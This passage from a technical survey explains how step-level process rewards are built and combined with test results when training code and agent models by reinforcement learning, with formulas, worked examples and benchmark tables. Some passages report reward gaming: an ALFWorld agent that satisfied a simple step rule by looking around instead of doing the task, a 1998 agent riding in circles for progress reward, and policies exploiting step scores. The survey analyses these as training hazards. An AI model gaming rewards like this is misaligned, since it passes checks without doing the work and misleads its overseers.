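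$$-\log \sigma(s_a - s_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If one version scores one point higher than the other, the model gives it a 73% chance of being the better one. Each attempt's reasoning gets a single score, so the method can rank two attempts but can't identify the faulty step in either.

To measure how well such models judge reasoning about code, Lishui Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 219 pairs of reasoning samples for LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-4o removed samples in which the code didn't follow the reasoning and sorted the rest into sound and flawed. Two of the researchers then checked its judgments by hand. A model that guessed would pick the better reasoning in a pair half the time.

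| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained as a judge | 53.8% |
| Same model, trained on numerical scores | 57.7% |
| Same model, trained on pairs | 62.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% |

Training on pairs helped, but the reward model still chose wrongly in more than a third of the 219 test pairs. The standard error is about three points, so its score is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4-Turbo's. On the code part of RewardBench, the same reward model picked the better of two finished solutions 88.6% of the time, so flawed reasoning seems much harder to recognise than a flawed program.

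Even 62.6% may overstate the reward model's accuracy, because the same Qwen model wrote both the benchmark's reasoning and the training pairs. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote half of the training data, accuracy fell to 55.3%. The researchers suggest that mixing two models' writing makes the differences in quality harder to learn. Another possibility is that the reward model had partly learned what good and bad reasoning look like in one model's style.

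### Reading scores from token probabilities

PRIME, a method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, scores every token without any step labels. It starts with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen. The other, the implicit PRM $\pi_\phi$, learns from test results. The reward for token $y_t$, given the text before it, is

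$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

with $\beta = 0.05$. These rewards add up to a score $r$ for the whole program, and training moves $\sigma(r)$ towards the program's test result. At the outset the two copies are identical, so every reward is zero. Suppose that after some training, the implicit PRM gives `0` a probability of 0.3 as the starting value of `best`, where the reference model gives it 0.6. The token's reward is then $0.05 \times \log 0.5 \approx -0.035$. Across a long program, many such small amounts can add up to a confident prediction.

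*AgentRM* (2025) interprets the sum of the formula's rewards up to a token as an estimate of the value of the text so far. The token's own reward is then the change in that value. That change is close to the advantage that Jia and colleagues recommend as a step score. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the idea, reports that adding step labels brought no further improvement on mathematics problems.

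The method takes little extra computation because it reuses the policy's rollouts and their test results. In PRIME's experiments, a training step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds with outcome rewards alone. Nearly all of the extra time was spent updating the implicit PRM. According to Cui and colleagues, estimating step labels by sampling takes about ten times as many rollouts.

Another test measured how often the implicit PRM scored a correct response higher than an incorrect one. A PRM trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses and then frozen started out accurate but gradually became less so as the policy changed. PRMs that kept training on the policy's new rollouts became more accurate. This test only compares whole responses, so a PRM can do well on it and still penalize the wrong token in a failing program.

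Implicit reward models may score steps partly on superficial features of the tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with explicit reward models, which compute the score in an added output layer. The two kinds can share the same data, loss function and underlying language model, but the implicit models relied more on superficial features and often generalised worse. In code, such a model might change its score when someone renames a variable, even though the program behaves the same. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to look for more faithful step scores.

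### Asking a general model about each step

A ready-made model can also judge the steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) cites an earlier system, SWE-PRM, that used commercial models to judge the steps of software engineering agents. However, large models are slow and expensive judges when every update involves thousands of steps. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead used a decision model, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities and writes no text. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a closed commercial decision model, without further training.

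Their two tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop, don't involve code. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, in which an agent might have to find a cup, heat it and put it in a cabinet. In WebShop, the agent has to search a simulated shop and buy a product that fits a description. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each step was one turn, consisting of an action and the environment's response.

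After each rollout, the decision model receives the task and a log of all the turns. For every turn it answers whether that turn made progress towards completing the task. The question also lists what counts, such as picking up an object the task needs, and what doesn't, such as returning to a searched place without a reason. The answer is a probability $p$, which becomes a step credit

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

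where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are here the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. The minimum of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from growing large. Training multiplies $c$ by a weight and adds it to the step's ordinary advantage.

On ALFWorld, the scores matched common sense before any training. Picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, while picking up another object scored 0.07. A first visit to a place scored 0.44 and a return visit 0.17. The scores also differed between steps in groups where every rollout failed, which was the case for 9 of the 16 groups in the first training iteration. Going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps in those groups, but 93% of the steps in the top tenth by credit.

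This comparison caused a problem on WebShop, where an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product. Buying scored 0.08 on average, while searching scored 0.46, so nearly every purchase fell below the average of all steps. In a pilot run, the agent went from 39 purchases in 128 episodes to 23 within three iterations. Jiajun Fan and colleagues fixed this by replacing $\mu$ with the average for the same kind of action, so that each purchase is compared with other purchases. They also reduced the weight from 1 to 0.3.

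The table gives success rates after training. GiGPO and GraphGPO are variants of GRPO that already score steps by comparing rollouts that pass through the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
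| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains were largest for plain GRPO. Most of the WebShop evaluation goals also appear in training, but a separate comparison on unseen goals, with one run per method, still showed a gain from 69.2% to 77.0%.

Scoring steps with a simple rule instead of judgment worked much worse. The rule gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to the rest. After 60 iterations, the agent trained with this rule succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping it complete the task.

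Scoring took about ten seconds per iteration on ALFWorld and cost less than $20 for a whole run. On four benchmarks for locating errors, judging a thousand items cost $10.70 to $27.20 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $0.06 to $0.73 with the decision model.

The log given to the decision model ends with whether the episode succeeded, so the scores could simply repeat the outcome. On ALFWorld they mostly didn't, since the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%. The WebShop question, however, includes an explicit instruction to use the outcome when judging which product was the right one to open.

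It is unclear how well this would work for code. A faulty line can look entirely reasonable, so it is harder to spot than an agent picking up the wrong object, which is fairly obvious from a log. GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did only moderately well on the 219 pairs from *ReCode*, but both date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

### Chance of success, correctness and quality

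| Source of the score | What it scores | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing prefixes | All lines so far | The policy can still reach a program that passes |
| Changing single lines | A line in its context | The line is likely to work with the rest of a known solution |
| Preference pairs | The whole reasoning | The reasoning is more accurate, rigorous and coherent |
| Implicit rewards | A token | The token raises the predicted test result |
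| DM-PRM | An agent's turn | A general model thinks the turn made progress |

Completing partial programs and implicit rewards both estimate the chance of eventual success. Changing single lines measures local correctness, and preference pairs measure the quality of reasoning. The question about progress used in DM-PRM combines elements of all three measures.

These ways of scoring a step can disagree about the same program. The brute-force program from the previous section, which divided enormous integers until it ran out of time, might contain no incorrect lines, so a check for local correctness could approve all of it. Its chance of success drops as soon as the policy commits to the slow algorithm, and a good judge of reasoning might mark it down even earlier, when the policy first proposes the idea. Conversely, the line `best = 0` is locally wrong, but a policy that often repairs its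 own mistakes could still have a good chance of success after writing it.

Local correctness is harder to define for an agent. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then goes straight back. The click was a poor decision, yet it barely affects the final result. Similarly, Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong idea can help reasoning by ruling out an approach. Scoring a step by its chance of leading to success handles both cases, but that chance depends on the policy's ability to recover, which changes during training. A PRM based on the outcomes of an early policy's attempts may therefore be too pessimistic about a later policy.

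## How can step scores and test results be combined in one policy update?

A policy-gradient update uses one advantage per token, so training with both test results and step scores requires combining them. Researchers have added step scores to the reward, added them to the advantage, and built them into PPO's value function. The choice affects which tokens a low score makes less likely, and whether the policy that earns the most reward also passes the most tests.

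### Adding line scores to the reward

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai and colleagues treat the PRM's scores as extra reward. The score for a line arrives at the newline token that ends it, and the test result $R$, which is 1 or 0, arrives at the end of the program. If the program has $T$ lines and the PRM gives line $m$ the score $s_m$, the reward at the end of line $m$ is

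$$r_m = \frac{\lambda s_m}{T} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } m = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The balance weight $\lambda$ sets how much the step scores count. Dividing by $T$ keeps their total between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, however long the program is. Dai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25 for programs that fail and 0.025 for programs that pass, so the scores matter mainly where the policy has not yet found a solution.

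A token can only affect what comes after it, so the update for each token uses its return, the sum of all rewards from that point to the end. Suppose a four-line program fails and the PRM gives its lines 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.8.

| Line | PRM score | Reward at the end of the line | Return from this line onward | Return from tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.0375 | −0.0375 | 0 |
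| 3 | −0.4 | −0.025 | −0.075 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

All the tokens in a line have the same return, because the reward arrives only when the line ends. Line 2 has a good score but a negative return, because the bad scores of the next two lines outweigh its own. Line 3 has the lowest return even though line 4 has the lowest score, because the return for line 3 includes the scores of both lines.

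PPO then subtracts the value function's prediction from each return to get the advantage. If the value function predicts zero everywhere, the advantages equal the returns in the table. As the value function learns to predict the usual step scores, a line gets a positive advantage only if it leads to more reward than usual.

The same sum works in GRPO. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies it to agents that call tools over many turns. The method assigns the outcome reward to the last turn and each process reward to its own turn, then adds them into returns before normalising. When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, subtracting the group's average removes the outcome and leaves the differences in step scores, so an all-fail group still produces an update. Each turn's advantage applies to all the tokens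 the policy wrote in that turn, including reasoning and tool-call arguments.

Line scores can also come from ordinary programming tools. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains a model to write components for React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. By default, a line that the compiler flags loses 1 point, and a line that breaks a style rule loses an amount based on the severity of the violation. A language model also picks the three most harmful lines and takes 0.1 to 0.3 points off each. The token-level reward combines these penalties with scores for the whole component and for its format.

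### One average for the whole program

Some methods first reduce the step scores to a single number. Zhang, Wu and colleagues proposed one for code in *O1-CODER* (2024), an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The policy develops a solution in pseudocode before writing the program, and a PRM scores each of the $m$ reasoning steps. The reward for the whole attempt is

$$\alpha R + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma^{\,j} s_j$$

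Here $\alpha$ divides the weight between the test result and the step scores, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering $\alpha$ during training so that the step scores gradually count for more. They report no reinforcement learning results for the formula.

Averaging the step scores discards their order. Without discounting, the scores 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.8 average 0.05, and so do the same scores in reverse, although one attempt started well and the other badly. Discounting would make the two averages differ, but every token of an attempt would still get the same advantage. When every program in a group fails, the averages can therefore rank the programs, but they don't help locate the mistake in any of them.

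*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the effect of combining step scores into a single number. The task was to write tests that both expose a bug and state the correct output. One method gave each reasoning step its own advantage. Four others reduced the same PRM scores to the last score, the mean, the product or the minimum, then added the result to the outcome reward. Separate advantages gave a higher joint success rate than any of the four, at 27.69%, compared with 25.17% for GRPO without step scores. The gain is modest, but because all five methods used the same PRM scores, the comparison isolates the value of keeping each score attached to its step.

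### Adding two advantages

A trainer can also turn the outcome and the step scores into advantages separately and then add them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this for an agent that edits movie trailers, with one turn as a step:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \lambda\,\frac{s_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage, which is the same for every token of attempt $i$. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards $R_i$. The second term uses $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, the mean and standard deviation of the scores for turn $t$ across all attempts at the task. (A small constant added to $\sigma$ and $\sigma_t$ prevents division by zero.) Every token in a turn gets the sum of the two terms. When every attempt in a group fails, the first term is zero, but the second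 usually isn't.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the same sum but compares each score with the scores of all steps from all attempts in the group. DM-PRM, the decision-model method from the previous section, originally did the same.

A step's advantage can depend heavily on what its score is compared with. Suppose a group contains two failing programs, A and B, whose PRM scores differ only on line 3. The table gives each line's process advantage in A, then in B. The last column shows the 2024 process version of GRPO, in which a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end.

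| Line | PRM scores | Compared with the same line | Compared with all lines | All lines, summed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.99 | −0.61 / 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 | 0.69 / 0.69 | −1.61 / −0.38 |
| 3 | −0.4 / 0.4 | −1 / 1 | −0.84 / 0.38 | −2.29 / −1.07 |
| 4 | −0.8 / −0.8 | 0 / 0 | −1.45 / −1.45 | −1.45 / −1.45 |

Comparing line 3 only with line 3 of the other program isolates the one place where the programs differ. But it ignores that both programs end badly, and it assumes that the third line does a similar job in each, which is often false. Comparing each line with all lines makes the last line less likely in both programs, which is what the trainer wants if that line is wrong. But scores often fall during a failed attempt, so this comparison can also penalise steps for coming late. The WebShop agent that bought less and less often had a similar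 problem, because nearly every purchase scored below the average step.

The 2024 version of GRPO used step scores in place of the outcome reward. It adds the scores of later steps to each step's advantage, so line 2 of program A gets −1.61 despite a good score. The newer methods leave out this sum, so a step's process advantage depends only on its own score. This works well when the scores already measure how much a step changed the chance of success. If they measure local correctness instead, a line that looks fine but commits the program to a hopeless approach keeps its positive advantage.

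PRIME, which derives its scores from token probabilities, and the related method PURE subtract the average of the other attempts but don't divide by the standard deviation, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a given $\lambda$ counts, as a later section explains. *PAPO* (2026) computes process advantages only among correct answers, so a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) uses the step scores to weight the loss instead of changing the reward.

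### Starting the value function from a PRM

Step scores can also improve PPO's value function, which makes a prediction at every token, without entering the reward. Dai and colleagues used a copy of their trained PRM, whose scores already resemble value estimates, as the initial value function, then continued training it as usual. They had built the PRM by taking the value function from an earlier PPO run and training it further on line labels.

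A better starting point for PPO's value function could help because these functions are often poor. *VinePPO* (2024) checked one on reasoning steps by sampling 256 endings from each step and averaging their results. The value function often rated hopeless steps as promising and vice versa. Its accuracy rose to only 65% during training, and for most of that time it was close to chance at picking the best next step.

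How an error in the value function affects the policy depends on how PPO computes the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the usual formula. Without discounting, it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \kappa^{\,l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value function's prediction for the text so far, and $\kappa$ (written $\lambda$ in the paper) is a number between 0 and 1. The advantage is just $\delta_t$ when $\kappa = 0$. When $\kappa = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$.

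Suppose the value function predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before the four lines of a program that then fails. With $\kappa = 0$, the lines get 0, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, so line 3 gets the largest penalty. With $\kappa = 1$, they get −0.5, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. The first two lines now get the largest penalties because the predictions were highest there and the program still failed. Over many attempts, successes from the same starting points offset these penalties.

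*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that value functions are a safer way to assign credit than process rewards, because a baseline doesn't change what training optimises on average. That reason holds strictly only at $\kappa = 1$, since Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate value function biases the update at any lower $\kappa$. The bias should shrink as the value function learns, whereas an error in a fixed process reward stays in the training objective throughout.

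Dai's PRM would also start with predictions on the wrong scale. It predicts whether at least one of 20 endings passes, as a number from −1 to 1, while a value function for pass/fail rewards should predict the chance that a single attempt passes. If the policy finishes a prefix correctly 5% of the time, the average label is 0.28, but the correct value is 0.05. At a 1% success rate, the average label is −0.64, but the correct value is 0.01. The PRM may therefore rank prefixes well while the first advantages computed from it are far off.

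Earlier work on training chatbots from human preferences usually started the value function as a copy of a reward model that scored finished answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) followed this practice because it can improve the first updates. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that this choice affected only early numerical stability, and that training converged to similar results either way.

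*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) explains a problem with using such a reward model as the value function for long reasoning. The model learns only from the last token, so it tends to score unfinished answers too low, which makes early tokens look better than they are. A PRM is trained on unfinished programs, so it should largely avoid this error.

The paper's remedy was to train the value function on attempts from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning began. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that several other projects also benefited from training the value function longer beforehand, and suggests using attempts from a variety of policies. Dai's PRM was trained in a similar way, on labels from four stages of an earlier run.

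### Rewarding changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. It uses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state. For code, this could be a PRM's score for the program so far. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in potential:

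$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For a program of $T$ lines, let $s_t$ be the text before line $t$ and $s_{T+1}$ the finished program, and set $\gamma = 1$ so that there is no discounting. The extra rewards from line $t$ to the end are

$$[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] + [\Phi(s_{t+2})-\Phi(s_{t+1})] + \dots + [\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_T)]$$

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to $\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. If the finished program always has a potential of zero, the return from line $t$ is

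$$G_t = R - \Phi(s_t)$$

The term $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the text before line $t$. For example, every possible line 3 after the same two opening lines has the same amount subtracted from its return, so the potential acts as a baseline. The potential can make the gradient estimate more or less noisy, but it does not change the average gradient or the best policy, even if the PRM is badly wrong.

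If the PRM's score for the complete program is kept as the final potential, the return becomes $R + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and the policy can increase it by writing programs that the PRM scores highly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the final potential must be zero and that the discount in the extra reward must match the one in the return. The PRM can keep learning between updates, as long as the same version provides all the potentials for an attempt.

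#### Why raw scores lack the guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless more is known about the task. In a 1998 experiment, an agent rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride a bicycle in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that potentials prevent this because a loss on one part of a loop cancels any gain on another. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts.

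Dividing by the number of lines removes the advantage of longer programs, but raw scores can still favour the wrong approach. Suppose a policy can solve a problem in two ways, each taking 20 lines. The first passes 20% of the time and otherwise goes wrong at line 6. The second passes 5% of the time and otherwise goes wrong only in the last line. Suppose also that the PRM correctly gives every line before the mistake +1 and every line from the mistake onward −1. The failed programs then average −0.5 and 0.9. With Dai's weights, the expected rewards are

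$$0.20 \times 1.025 + 0.80 \times 0.25 \times (-0.5) = 0.105$$

$$0.05 \times 1.025 + 0.95 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.265$$

Training would favour the second approach, even though it passes the tests only a quarter as often as the first. If the step scores were used as potentials, the expected rewards would be 0.20 for the first approach and 0.05 for the second, each minus the same constant.

#### What a potential can still do

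The drawback of this guarantee is that when full returns drive the update, the potential acts as a baseline, so it adds no information about which line to write. The extra rewards over a whole attempt sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on the prompt. GRPO compares whole attempts, so it would cancel this term, and a group in which every attempt fails would still produce no update.

A potential can help locate a mistake if later rewards count for less. In Dai's five-line example from the previous section, the policy could still finish the program after line 3 but not after line 4. If the potential is 1 while the policy can still succeed and 0 afterwards, a failed program gets an extra reward of −1 for line 4 and 0 for the other lines. Full returns count the −1 against each of lines 1 to 4, while an update that uses only each line's immediate reward counts it against line 4 alone.

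Schulman and colleagues show that PPO's advantage formula does this kind of discounting. If the potential is the value function, the shaped reward is $\delta_t$, and $\kappa$ further discounts later shaped rewards. Lowering $\kappa$ puts the blame closer to the mistake, but gives up the guarantee unless the potential is the policy's true value function. If it is, the change in potential is the step's advantage, which is the score that Jia and colleagues recommend.

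*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the ideal score similarly: positive for valid steps, negative at the first error and zero after it. The paper aims for this score but claims no guarantee, since it has no access to the true value function. *TACO* (2026), on agents that use tools, also scores the change in potential, but then applies GRPO's normalisation. It too uses the theorem to justify the form of its reward and claims no guarantee for the whole method.

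#### The link to value initialisation

Potentials and a head start for the value function are closely related. The following identity shows why:

$$r + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{\text{extra reward}} + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \;=\; r + \gamma\,[V(s')+\Phi(s')] - [V(s)+\Phi(s)]$$

A learner that receives the extra reward and has the value estimate $V$ computes the same correction as a learner that receives no extra reward but has the estimate $V + \Phi$. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of values for actions, two such learners make the same updates throughout training if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between action values.

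Starting PPO's value function from a PRM is therefore similar to using the PRM as a potential. For PPO, the two are exactly equivalent only at the start of training, because one update to a neural network changes its predictions for many states at once. Bahrpeyma cautions against applying the equivalence to such networks without qualification.

Neither approach is guaranteed to speed up learning. Wiewiora points out that starting values that are too low can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A PRM that scores hard programs too low could have a similar effect. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential changed the results, although in theory it should make no difference.

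### The forms compared

| Form | Tokens that a step score affects | Can it change which policy is best? | Signal in an all-fail group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum at line ends | The scored line and everything before it | Yes | Yes, different for each line |
| One average per attempt | All tokens equally | Yes | Yes, if the averages differ, but the same for every line |
| Two advantages added | The scored step, and earlier ones if the method sums the scores | Yes | Yes, different for each step, unless a gate blocks it |
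| PRM as initial value function | Any token, through the predictions before and after it | Not at $\kappa = 1$; below that, wrong predictions bias the update | At $\kappa = 1$, only a baseline effect that averages out; below that, falls in the prediction mark likely mistakes |
| Change in potential | With full returns, only the line that follows the scored text | Not with full returns and a final potential of zero | With full returns, none on average; with later rewards discounted, falls in the potential mark likely mistakes |

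## Do step scores improve models that write whole programs?

In most published comparisons, adding step scores to test results raises a code model's pass rate by a few percentage points over test results alone. The two best-documented comparisons used models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters and report one result for each setting. DeepSeek, which trained a much larger model, tried step scores and abandoned them.

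### Line scores in PPO

*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* has the most complete comparison. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's Doubao-Lite, on example answers, then trained them with PPO on a dataset that included about 30,000 coding problems with unit tests. The outcome-only version of each model used a pass/fail reward. Three other versions also used a PRM to add line scores to the reward, to initialize the value function, or to do both.

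The table gives pass@1 in percent on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, in that order, based on ten programs per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67.8 / 58.1 / 24.9 | 59.3 / 59.9 / 23.5 |
| Test results only | 73.8 / 62.4 / 27.5 | 65.1 / 61.9 / 28.2 |
| With line scores | 76.0 / 63.4 / 28.5 | 70.0 / 62.1 / 28.9 |
| With value function started from PRM | 75.4 / 63.1 / 29.6 | 69.8 / 63.3 / 28.2 |
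| With both | 74.3 / 65.4 / 30.1 | 70.9 / 63.8 / 29.8 |

Line scores alone beat test results alone in all six comparisons. Initializing the value function from the PRM beat test results alone in five and tied in the sixth. On LiveCodeBench, this initialization raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.1 points, twice the gain from line scores. That model could therefore get much of the PRM's benefit without step scores in the reward, where the policy can learn to exploit them. Doubao-Lite, by contrast, gained 0.7 points from line scores and nothing from the initialization. Each model did best on MBPP and LiveCodeBench with both methods.

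These differences are small. LiveCodeBench had 612 problems, so the combined gains of 2.6 and 1.6 points amount to about 16 and 10 problems. All three PRM versions of a model are also compared with the same outcome-only run, so if that run happened to score unusually low, all three would look better than they are.

Doubao-Lite's 29.8% depended on training the PRM only on failed programs with a correctable prefix. Training it on the full data left the policy below the outcome-only model, as did using only problems with mixed results (26.9%) and leaving out problems the policy never solved (27.8%). The researchers compared all four selections on LiveCodeBench, the benchmark they also used to measure the final gain, so the 29.8% partly reflects picking the best of four.

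In the results by difficulty, step scores didn't help most on problems the policy almost never solves, although the theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu implies they could. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, using the PRM in both ways moved Qwen2.5-7B from 1.4% to 1.7% and Doubao-Lite from 1.7% to 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained most on easy problems, from 60.9% to 66.3%, and Doubao-Lite on medium ones, from 7.2% to 12.0%. One likely reason is that the labels are least reliable on the hardest problems.

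Step scores did widen the range of training problems that Doubao-Lite could solve. With 30 attempts per problem, the version that used the PRM in both ways solved nearly 4% more problems than the outcome-only version. By contrast, partial credit for tests lowered pass@16 in experiments by Li and colleagues.

The benefit also depended on response length. Policies trained with the PRM did consistently better on responses of more than 100 tokens, roughly ten lines of code, and the same or slightly worse on shorter ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the policy has already explored short problems well, so on those problems the PRM acts like a biased scorer of the whole program. However, the comparison groups responses by their own length, so the long responses from two policies may belong to different problems.

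None of these figures includes the compute used to label programs or the fact that the method builds its PRM from a finished run of the outcome-only baseline. Labeling one 40-line program can take up to 120 sampled endings. Dai and colleagues say this requires a lot of compute, and they found that scores on LiveCodeBench kept rising as they labeled more programs. The outcome-only model received no extra training to match, so part of its deficit might disappear if both methods had the same total computing budget.

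### Scores for the reasoning before the code

In *ReCode*, Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,000 coding problems. Their baseline rewarded the model for passing all tests and for answering in the right format. ReCode added a single score for the written reasoning, but only when the program passed. The average score over nine benchmark columns was 50.4% before training, 54.9% with the baseline and 58.5% with ReCode.

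The nine columns are not independent, because HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse the problems of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests, and LiveCodeBench contributes three columns, one for each level of difficulty. Its easy column covers only 41 problems. ReCode solved four more of them than the baseline did, and that difference accounts for almost a third of the 3.6-point gain in the average.

For LiveCodeBench, the reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved problems. The runs marked "400 steps" were shorter experiments.

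| Policy and training | Easy (of 41) | Medium (of 53) | Hard (of 72) | Total (of 166) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 23 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| GRPO, pass/fail | 24 | 8 | 7 | 39 |
| ReCode | 28 | 11 | 7 | 46 |
| GRPO, graded errors, 400 steps | 26 | 8 | 6 | 40 |
| ReCode, 400 steps | 27 | 8 | 7 | 42 |
| ReCode with graded errors, 400 steps | 31 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 28 | 17 | 6 | 51 |
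| GRPO, pass/fail, 400 steps | 34 | 12 | 8 | 54 |
| ReCode, 400 steps | 34 | 17 | 9 | 60 |

In the main experiment, ReCode solved seven more problems than GRPO. The strength of this evidence depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. If ReCode solved everything that GRPO did and seven problems more, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 2% of the time. If ReCode solved 14 problems that GRPO missed but missed seven that GRPO solved, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 19% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

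ReCode's lead was smaller against a better outcome reward, the graded-error reward, which gave 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 steps, ReCode was only two problems ahead. Combining the two rewards added three more problems. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that scores for reasoning and grades for errors complement each other.

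The results for Qwen3-4B are encouraging because the reward model was not retrained for the new policy, which suggests that one set of labels can serve several policies. Most of ReCode's lead over GRPO on this model came from medium problems, where the number solved fell from 17 to 12 with GRPO but stayed at 17 with ReCode. The reasoning score may therefore have protected an ability the model already had.

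The quality of the reward model also seems to matter. When Fan and colleagues replaced theirs with the general-purpose Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the policy did worse over the first 500 steps. The policy trained with their own reward model wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the policy trained on outcome rewards alone, so its higher score did not come from longer reasoning.

ReCode counts the reasoning score only for programs that pass, so it learns no more than GRPO does from a group in which every program fails. It can still learn from a group in which every program passes, by favoring the programs with better reasoning. Its gains therefore provide little evidence about whether step scores help on problems the policy cannot yet solve, which was the original reason for adding them. Fan and colleagues also capped training outputs at 4,000 tokens, while current reasoning models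 can write more than 30,000 before they answer.

### Gains that are harder to interpret

Ye and colleagues, who trained their PRM on single-line changes to correct programs, report a pass rate on MBPP and HumanEval 10.5% above the base model and 5.1% above outcome-only reinforcement learning. They don't specify in their introduction whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the outcome-only pass rate were 40%, a relative gain of 5.1% would be only two percentage points. In the abstract of the published version, they report the advantage in complex coding tasks but give no figure.

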